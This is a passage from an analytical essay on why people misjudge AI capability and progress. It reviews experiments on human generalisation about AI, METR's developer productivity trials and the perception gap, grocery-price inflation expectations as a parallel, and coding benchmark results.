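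### Which assumptions matter

Much of the model's mathematics is for convenience. Gans shows that the gaps users meet are longer on average than the average gap whenever knowledge points are unevenly spaced, though they are twice as long only if the points are scattered completely at random. The effect disappears if the spacing is perfectly even. It remains if tasks vary in many ways instead of lying on a line, but its size may change.

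The result assumes that the benchmark counts every gap equally and that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, so that long gaps contain more of them. The second assumption is doubtful, because AI companies have good reason to train their models on the tasks people bring most often. If people spent 80% of their time in the short gaps, the average gap they met would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and AI would seem better to them than the benchmark suggests.

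In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later version of the work, Gans (2026) calls the gap between benchmark performance and performance in use an *exposure effect*. An organisation gets worse results than the benchmark exactly when it uses AI most for the tasks AI handles worst. This is the covariance formula again, with errors in place of gains. Two organisations can therefore have opposite experiences of the same system. The January version couldn't explain this by task mix because it assumed tasks were evenly spread.

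Both versions describe the performance that people meet. Neither tests whether people mistake it for AI's performance in general.

### A measured parallel in grocery prices

Economists have tested for that kind of mistake in people's expectations of inflation. Households buy different goods, so prices rise faster for some than for others. In *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations*, D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues (2021) used a panel of American households that scan the barcodes of what they buy. They calculated each household's own grocery inflation and asked its members in June 2015 and June 2016 what they expected overall inflation to be over the next 12 months. The main sample had 59,126 people.

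Households in the top eighth by grocery inflation expected inflation to be 0.5 percentage points higher than those in the bottom eighth did. The difference grew to 0.7 points when the researchers weighted goods by how often people bought them instead of how much they spent on them. When the analysis included both measures, the one based on spending no longer mattered. Actual inflation was around 1% at the time, so these differences are considerable.

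The link also held when the same person's answers were compared across the two surveys, so lasting traits such as education or financial knowledge can't explain it. Price rises affected expectations more than price cuts did. Goods that people had stopped buying had no detectable influence, even though their prices were still on the shelves.

If people form impressions of AI in the same way, their many quick questions might shape their view more than one important project does, and the tasks they never give to AI might not shape it at all. News about AI's successes in other fields would do little to correct that skewed view. This is a guess based on shopping data, though, and people may well pay more attention to news about AI than to the price of a cereal they no longer buy.

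The study also suggests that the error could be smaller than in the worked example, where the programmer treats their own average as the overall average. In the grocery data, a household whose own inflation was one standard deviation higher (about 7 points) expected overall inflation to be only 0.17 points higher. Personal grocery inflation explained less than 10% of the differences between people's expectations, although D'Acunto and colleagues think noisy survey answers hide some of its influence. The average person expected inflation of 4.67%, so most people's expectations were too high whatever they bought. People's views of AI could also contain a large shared error unrelated to their task mix.

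### No agreed basket for AI

Government statisticians publish an official basket of goods for inflation, so researchers can measure how far a household's guess is from the published rate. AI has no equivalent basket of tasks. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks that aim to measure economically valuable work (GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents) and found that they cover quite different jobs. APEX-Agents tests tasks that come from highly paid office jobs and take an expert a couple of hours.

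Records of AI use don't provide a neutral mix of tasks either, because each service attracts different users. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) used records from different services to measure how exposed occupations were to AI, then estimated how employment changed in the more exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. Changing only the service changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. Even records from the consumer and business versions of one company's service gave estimates with opposite signs.

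Progress has no agreed unit either, and combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't provide one. The forum post *General capability* points out that the distance between two scores on such an index depends on the index's modelling assumptions. Averaging gains of 40, 10 and 5 points, as in the worked example, assumes that the points are comparable.

### Which mix is the right one?

The main objection to calling anyone's view skewed is that the right task mix depends on the question. The reference mix of 10% coding, 40% writing and 50% advice might suit a question about everyday use of AI. For someone asking how much AI will help with their own job, the right mix is their own, so the error is zero by definition. The programmer's mix may even be close to right for predicting when AI will automate AI research, since much of that work is programming.

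With the gains from the example, changing the reference mix changes who is wrong:

| Reference mix (coding/writing/advice) | True average gain | Programmer's error | Novelist's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/40/50% | 10.5 | +23 | −1.5 |
| 50/30/20% | 24 | +9.5 | −15 |
| 80/10/10% | 33.5 | 0 | −24.5 |

The two people differ by 24.5 points in every row, so if they are answering the same question, they can't both be right, whatever the correct mix is. But when a programmer says that AI is improving fast and a novelist says that it isn't, each may be talking about their own field, in which case they may not disagree. To show that someone's judgement is skewed, a researcher has to ask a question specific enough to fix the reference mix, such as how often AI can complete a given set of tasks.

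The average gain isn't always the best measure, even when it is weighted by the right mix. METR expects the timing of automation in AI research to depend on progress in the last skills that AI masters. Suppose the programmer works in AI research and spends 80% of their working time coding. If AI did all the coding instantly, the other 20% of the work would still take as long, so the programmer could work at most five times as fast. The slow progress in that 20% could matter more for predicting full automation than the 40-point gain in coding.

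## Experiments on how people extrapolate from the tasks they have seen

The calculations above assume the third step of the claim, that people treat AI's results on their own tasks as typical of AI in general. This is hard to check by surveying users, because they choose both their tasks and their tools. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose which of an AI's successes and failures each person sees, then ask how well that person expects it to do on other tasks.

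### Consultants and the jagged frontier

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues had 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group work with or without it. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe the results. These may still show how people judge AI, but not what it can do now, because GPT-4 is long obsolete.

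About half of the consultants did 18 tasks related to developing a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas and writing marketing copy. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

The other half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, while a careful consultant could solve it by reading the figures together with the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, and the rate was about 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

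Both kinds of task were ordinary consulting work, but Dell'Acqua warned, according to MIT Sloan, that the boundary between them was not obvious even to highly skilled workers. This counts against the task-mix claim, which predicts that people will be roughly right about AI in the work they know. The consultants misjudged AI in their own field, as did the software developers in the next section, who were wrong about how much it sped them up.

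However, the experiment doesn't show that the consultants extrapolated from earlier successes. Each consultant did only one of the two kinds of task, and the main results compare the quality of their work, not their expectations of GPT-4. A fluent wrong answer could have persuaded even a consultant who had no opinion about AI's other abilities.

### What one answer tells people about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured extrapolation directly. They use the term *human generalization function* for the way a person's expectation about one question depends on how the AI answered another. Their survey worked like this:

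1. A respondent reads a question, perhaps about metabolism, and estimates the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The survey doesn't name the model.
2. The respondent sees how the model did on a different question, perhaps about chemistry.
3. The respondent estimates the chance for the first question again.

The change between the two estimates measures how far the person generalised. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

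People mostly generalised between subjects that seem related. Judging by their responses, a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change someone's expectations about metabolism. A right answer about a television sitcom would probably not change their view of the model's arithmetic. Mistakes also had more influence than successes. For random pairs, the program's predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

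So a programmer who watches AI fix a bug may draw no conclusion about how well it writes novels. That would be sensible, and like the grocery data, it suggests a smaller error than the one in the worked example. But a single answer is weak evidence, and thousands of fixed bugs might change a person's general opinion of AI even if each one has no detectable effect.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people generalised more broadly, expecting an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, call this a "general intelligence bias". This finding may be compatible with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, because if people begin with a firm idea of how good AI is overall, they will expect similar results everywhere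 and won't change their minds after one more answer.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predictions about AI with their predictions about other people, using 585 pairs of questions from high-school chemistry and a set of logic puzzles. Respondents knew that the answers came from either a human or an AI but not which. The more confident they were of a correct answer, the more often a human gave one, but their confidence was a much less reliable guide to whether an AI would. This was a small test on two subjects, but it suggests that people use rules of thumb that work for humans but fail for AI.

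### How a better model can give worse results

A stronger model can leave people worse off if they rely on it for tasks it does badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who realises that the weaker model can only do arithmetic gives it 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user, assuming that the stronger model can do all of mathematics, gives it 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The stronger model is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That may be true of medical advice, but probably not of ideas for a birthday present.

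To test real models, the researchers scored how well each one's results matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the person's estimate of the chance that it will. The score for the question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The first term rewards confidence when the model is right, and the second rewards doubt when it is wrong. The number α sets how much a mistake matters. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. These are the scores for three of the eight models:

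| Model | Use AI if at least 50% sure | Use AI if at least 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted very heavily. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people would have given GPT-4 a chance of slightly over 60% of correctly answering questions it failed.

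The evidence that GPT-4 was worse than small models is thin, though. The scores in the right-hand column differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The estimates of *b* also came from a program that the researchers trained to imitate their respondents, not from people using these models. The reasoning in the calculus example is sound regardless of the scores, and it shows why a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better results for someone who misjudges where the model is strong.

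### Judging AI by what people find difficult

People often assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong.

An August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. The 911 people who predicted its results gave it, on average, about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest. People predicting another person's results expected a larger drop, from about 85% to 30%.

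Participants then saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their prediction for a different, difficult problem. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

This is a sensible way to judge people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, with these chances of answering correctly:

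| | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 99% | 90% |
| Hard problem | 60% | 20% |

A wrong answer on the easy problem lowers the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 9%, because a weak student is ten times as likely to make that mistake. A wrong answer on the hard problem lowers it only to 33%. A right answer raises it to 75% on the hard problem, but only to 52% on the easy one.

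The same reasoning fails for ChatGPT 3.5, which got about one problem in five wrong at every level of difficulty. A mistake on an easy problem was no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the error as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person judges AI correctly, and if it is 1, they assume that tasks are exactly as hard for AI as they are for people.

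Human projection could mislead both of Karpathy's groups. A programmer who sees AI solve a hard problem would expect too much of it on simple tasks, and someone who sees it fail the car-wash question would expect too little of it on hard ones. Their tasks would determine which mistake they make, though neither needs an unusual task mix to make one.

### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 117 participants to choose, 60 times, whether a human or an AI would answer a problem. After each choice, participants found out whether that answer was right, so they could learn where AI was useful. The problems came in two colours. Humans did better on the easy "blue" ones (78% correct against 66%), and the AI did much better on the hard "green" ones (66% against 23%). The best plan was therefore to use the AI only for green problems.

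At the end, participants chose who would answer a final set of problems of each colour. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for both colours. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human traits, 15% did. Labels and advance descriptions also affect how people rate AI's writing and art, but in this experiment the "black box" presentation made people's choices more accurate.

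Most participants found the best plan in both versions (55% with the chatbot and 73% with the black box). So people can learn that an AI is good at one kind of task and bad at another, at least when the two kinds are marked by colour and every result appears immediately. In ordinary work, tasks aren't colour-coded, and it may take weeks to find out that an answer was wrong.

Users of a real product also reacted to how strange a mistake seemed. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents failed answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They had paired answers to the same question that other parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. For example, if someone asked which car seat to buy, the more understandable mistake might be advice on where to install a car seat, and the other might be a discussion of baby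 food brands.

Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost 75% more trust in the chatbot, Dewey, than parents who saw the more understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the first group chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it (about 6 and 15 people), so the difference in real use is uncertain. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of a few odd replies may have missed good advice.

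### Do mistakes on easy tasks make people use AI less?

A more recent experiment found less evidence of this in what people were willing to pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

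Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. For each diagram, they stated the most they would pay, and a computer picked a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid that price and received 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. Because the bid didn't affect the price, participants had a reason to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a 60% chance of success is worth 30 cents.

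The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who expected the success rates they had just seen would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. So participants generalised in the right direction, but much less than those rates justified. Some of their caution may have been reasonable, because in the second part they had to write the instructions for the tool themselves.

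The average bid was 23 cents when the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents when it failed on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. They suggest that participants could easily spot both patterns and so could tell what the tool was good at, even when its mistakes were unlike a person's.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Dreyfuss and Raux found that an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a hard one. In the bidding experiment, 5 points would be worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed an effect of that size. Averaging the bids could also hide a change. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones,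 leaving the average unchanged.

Opinions did shift as human projection predicts. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the experiment, and failures on easy tasks worsened these ratings slightly more than failures on hard ones. The statements are about AI in general, so this is a small but direct sign that people generalise from a few diagrams to AI as a whole. It could also explain part of the difference between the experiments' results, since a mistake can lower someone's opinion of a tool without changing what they would pay to use it.

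People may also keep a high opinion of an AI after many failures if they blame themselves for those failures. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people, recruited through a London university, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up information and plan a trip. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt.

### Does experience help?

Anthis and colleagues found a hint that familiarity with AI matters. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five failures on easy diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five on hard diagrams. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. But this came from a follow-up analysis of many small groups, and it compared participants by how much they read or watched about AI, not by how much they used it.

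In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found that experience did not help people with a related kind of prediction. They asked people to make economic choices, such as between a safe payment and a risky one, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had.

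More experienced users of AI were no more accurate, and there was no evidence that they relied much less on their own choices as a guide. The study measured preferences rather than ability, so the result may not carry over to judging whether AI can write a contract. It fits the earlier calculation that seeing more tasks of the same kind can't remove the error from an unusual mix. Experienced users may have used AI a lot without ever checking their predictions about it.

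### Beliefs about ability now, not about progress

All these experiments measured beliefs about how capable an AI was at the time, either through people's predictions of how well it would do on another task or through whether they relied on it. None measured beliefs about how fast AI was improving. A person's task mix can make the level look too high and the gain too small, as it did for the user with three-minute tasks.

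Errors in judging how capable AI is at a given time could still distort a person's view of progress. Someone might dismiss AI after it fails at an easy task one year, then decide it has made a huge leap when the next model succeeds at a hard one. Human projection would exaggerate both judgements, so the person would greatly overestimate the progress.

To test beliefs about the rate of AI progress, researchers could show some participants an old and a new model's attempts at programming, and show others the same two models' short stories. They could then ask everyone how much better the new model is at a third task, such as planning a budget, and compare the answers with the measured difference. Ideally, participants would see the examples over months instead of minutes, because people form their opinions of AI progress over years of using AI.

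## Software developers' felt and measured speed with AI

Programming is one of the things AI does best, and many developers use AI all day. If regular use were enough to judge AI well, developers should know how much it helps them.

Most of the evidence from developers is about misjudging AI's effect on their own tasks, as when a developer thinks AI halves the time they spend fixing bugs but it actually saves none. The task-mix claim is about people who judge their own tasks correctly but wrongly extend that judgement to other work. For example, a developer might be right that AI halves their bug-fixing time but wrong to expect it to halve a nurse's workload too.

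### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. All of them worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. For each task, the trial went like this:

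1. The developer chose a real job that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.
3. They did the work, usually while recording their screen, and submitted it to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
4. They reported how long it had taken, including any changes after the review.

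At the end of the study, they also estimated how much AI had changed their times overall. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

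After adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, they found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result come to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
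| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The *perception gap* is the difference between the effect people think AI had and the measured effect. Here it was 39 percentage points, because the developers believed AI had cut their times by 20% when it had raised them by 19%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers would have been wrong by 22 points, so the evidence for the perception gap is stronger than the evidence for a large slowdown.

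The experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', although the experts had a detailed description of the trial and stood to earn money for accuracy. The economists and the machine learning experts made almost identical forecasts. If their own use of AI had shaped those forecasts, the machine learning experts, who presumably program more, should have been more optimistic. Both groups may have relied on earlier experiments, most of which had found that AI makes programmers faster.

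### Why people think they are faster

The developers were wrong about the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes never finds out whether it would have taken 50 minutes or 90 without it. Developers may also mistake ease for speed. In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some told the researchers that working this way took less effort.

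*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured time and effort separately in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were small and everyday, such as naming five Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while the researchers randomly assigned others to do them alone or with a chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
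|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but misjudged how much time the chatbot would save. The saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easiest tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 49 seconds. But people who used AI reported less mental effort than those working alone (1.74 versus 2.36 on a seven-point scale).

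Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. The people who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group, and were less likely to think they would be faster without it. The sessions were brief and each task took only a minute or two, so we can't infer from them what a programmer learns in a year. But METR's developers had spent much longer with AI and made the same mistake about much bigger tasks.

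### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* said at the time that citing the result three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, and METR considers both estimates unreliable.

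The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More declined to take part, since they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

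A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and five take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI helps least, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The same problem may have affected the first trial, because the developer who warned against citing it also held back daunting tasks and large new projects.

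However, developers decide which tasks to hold back by guessing where AI would help, and the first trial showed that such guesses can be badly wrong. If the guesses were no better than chance, leaving those tasks out would not bias the result. METR's correction therefore depends on the developers being at least partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. It raises the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by using deliberately high values.

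Agents also made it hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent spends an hour on one task while its user finishes another, it isn't obvious how much time to count for each task.

### What the evidence shows in late 2026

The slowdown that METR's first trial found in 2025 is out of date. METR judged that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than that trial found, and models have improved a lot since then. It is less clear how much faster developers are now.

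METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. However, the pilot had no group working without AI. The task was also of a kind where AI tends to be strongest, because a computer can easily measure how fast a program runs.

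From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export control directive left all customers without Fable 5. The best replacement, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this interruption as a natural experiment. It compares how often projects accepted changes from Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with the rate for developers who had never used the model. It finds that developers did not get more of their ordinary work done with the higher-scoring model.

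Both results can be right. A developer can finish a change sooner and still wait just as long for someone to review it. Developers may also give better models harder jobs, which could keep the acceptance rate the same.

In surveys, people report much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. METR attributes the difference to AI changing which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour, when it would have taken several days by hand and wasn't important enough to justify that time.

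METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the perception gap, or they may do different work. METR also looked at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. Only two had public work it could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

There is also evidence from inside an AI company, though it measures the company's progress rather than one developer's speed. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

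### Different work within one profession

Some developers disagree about AI because they do different kinds of programming. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. The developers said AI performed badly in large, complicated code bases and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. That task is unusually easy for AI because its training data contains many similar programs.

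How much a mistake matters also makes a difference. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much AI agents help Anthropic's researchers, starting from the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of

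8^β

If β is 0.5, this is 2.83, so eight times as much code makes a researcher less than three times as productive.

Kwa then assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In one version, where researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Total output rises by a factor of 2.49. If so, AI could speed up one person's coding eight times as much as a colleague's, even with the same tools. But the size of this difference comes from Kwa's assumption, not from measurements. Kwa also says AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that is barely useful, and that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

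Besides writing code, building software requires deciding what to build, reviewing the code and releasing the product. Kwa cites Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had mostly sped up engineering, not research judgement.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished tasks and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

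An MIT-led study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that AI increased software releases less than it increased coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started or worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. A developer who spends the day writing code might therefore see AI transforming the job, while a manager who counts releases might see a much smaller change.

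### How the standard changes the result

Even two developers who give AI the same task may disagree about whether it succeeded. One might check only that the code works, while the other has to maintain it for years. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the stricter question of whether a project's maintainer would merge the change (accept it into the project).

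Cognition, the company behind the benchmark and the coding agent Devin, released a harder version in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The requests are less complete than the long, exact descriptions in most coding benchmarks, so the model has to work out some of the requirements from the existing code. For example, a request might mention a bug in one place when a thorough developer would also fix the same bug in another.

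Here are GPT-6 Astra's scores on four coding benchmarks, including the two from OpenAI's announcement of the model:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% |

The best model in Cognition's October comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% on the new version. A change gets zero if it fails an essential requirement and otherwise earns points for each requirement it meets, so the score isn't the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

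The lower scores probably come from bigger tasks as well as the stricter standard. The model solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Scores also fell much more for some models than for others. Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points, while Muse Wonder fell by 23, from 47.0% to 24.3%. A developer who judged the two models on the older tasks would have thought them fairly close.

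In Majors' story, the conference speaker finished rewrites in weeks, while the colleagues were still cleaning up months later. They may have been judging the code by different standards. Both could have been right if the code worked but should not have been merged.

### When both mistakes happen together

A developer can misjudge AI's effect on their own work and then apply that wrong estimate to other work. Let *b* be the percentage of time they believe AI saves them, *t* the percentage it really saves them, and *u* the percentage it saves on the other work. Their error about the other work is

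*b* − *u* = (*b* − *t*) + (*t* − *u*)

Here *b* − *t* is the perception gap, and *t* − *u* is the real difference between the two kinds of work.

In METR's first trial, *b* was 20 and *t* was −19. Suppose one of those developers had used their own experience to guess how much AI would help with the basic web server in Peng's experiment, where *u* was 56. The error would be

20 − 56 = 39 + (−75) = −36

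The developer would overestimate AI on their own code by 39 points and still underestimate it on the web server by 36. If they had known AI's true effect on their own code, their guess about the web server would have been 75 points too low. The numbers come from experiments with different people and tools, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that measuring AI's effect on your own work more carefully doesn't necessarily improve your judgement of how much it helps with other people's.

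In its trials, METR measured the gap between developers' felt and actual speed with AI but didn't ask them about other people's work. The trials therefore can't show whether developers expect too much of AI in other fields, as the task-mix claim predicts. Researchers could test this by also asking developers how much time AI saves on tasks such as writing a contract or planning lessons, then measuring the savings for people who do those jobs.

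## How writers, artists and lay audiences judge AI work

METR could check developers' impressions by timing their work. The quality of a short story or a painting can't be measured that way, so how good AI seems at making them depends partly on who is judging. Researchers therefore use *blind tests*, in which judges compare pieces without knowing whether a person or an AI made them.

### Imitating fifty authors

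Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and could take as long as they liked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

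For 30 living authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on each author's books:

1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into short passages.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's own words.
4. The trained copy then wrote a new passage from an outline. The researchers had kept the original of that passage out of the training.

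The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose which of the pair imitated it more closely.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If AI wins a share *p* of the comparisons, the odds of a judge choosing the AI passage are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of choosing the human one are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

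odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

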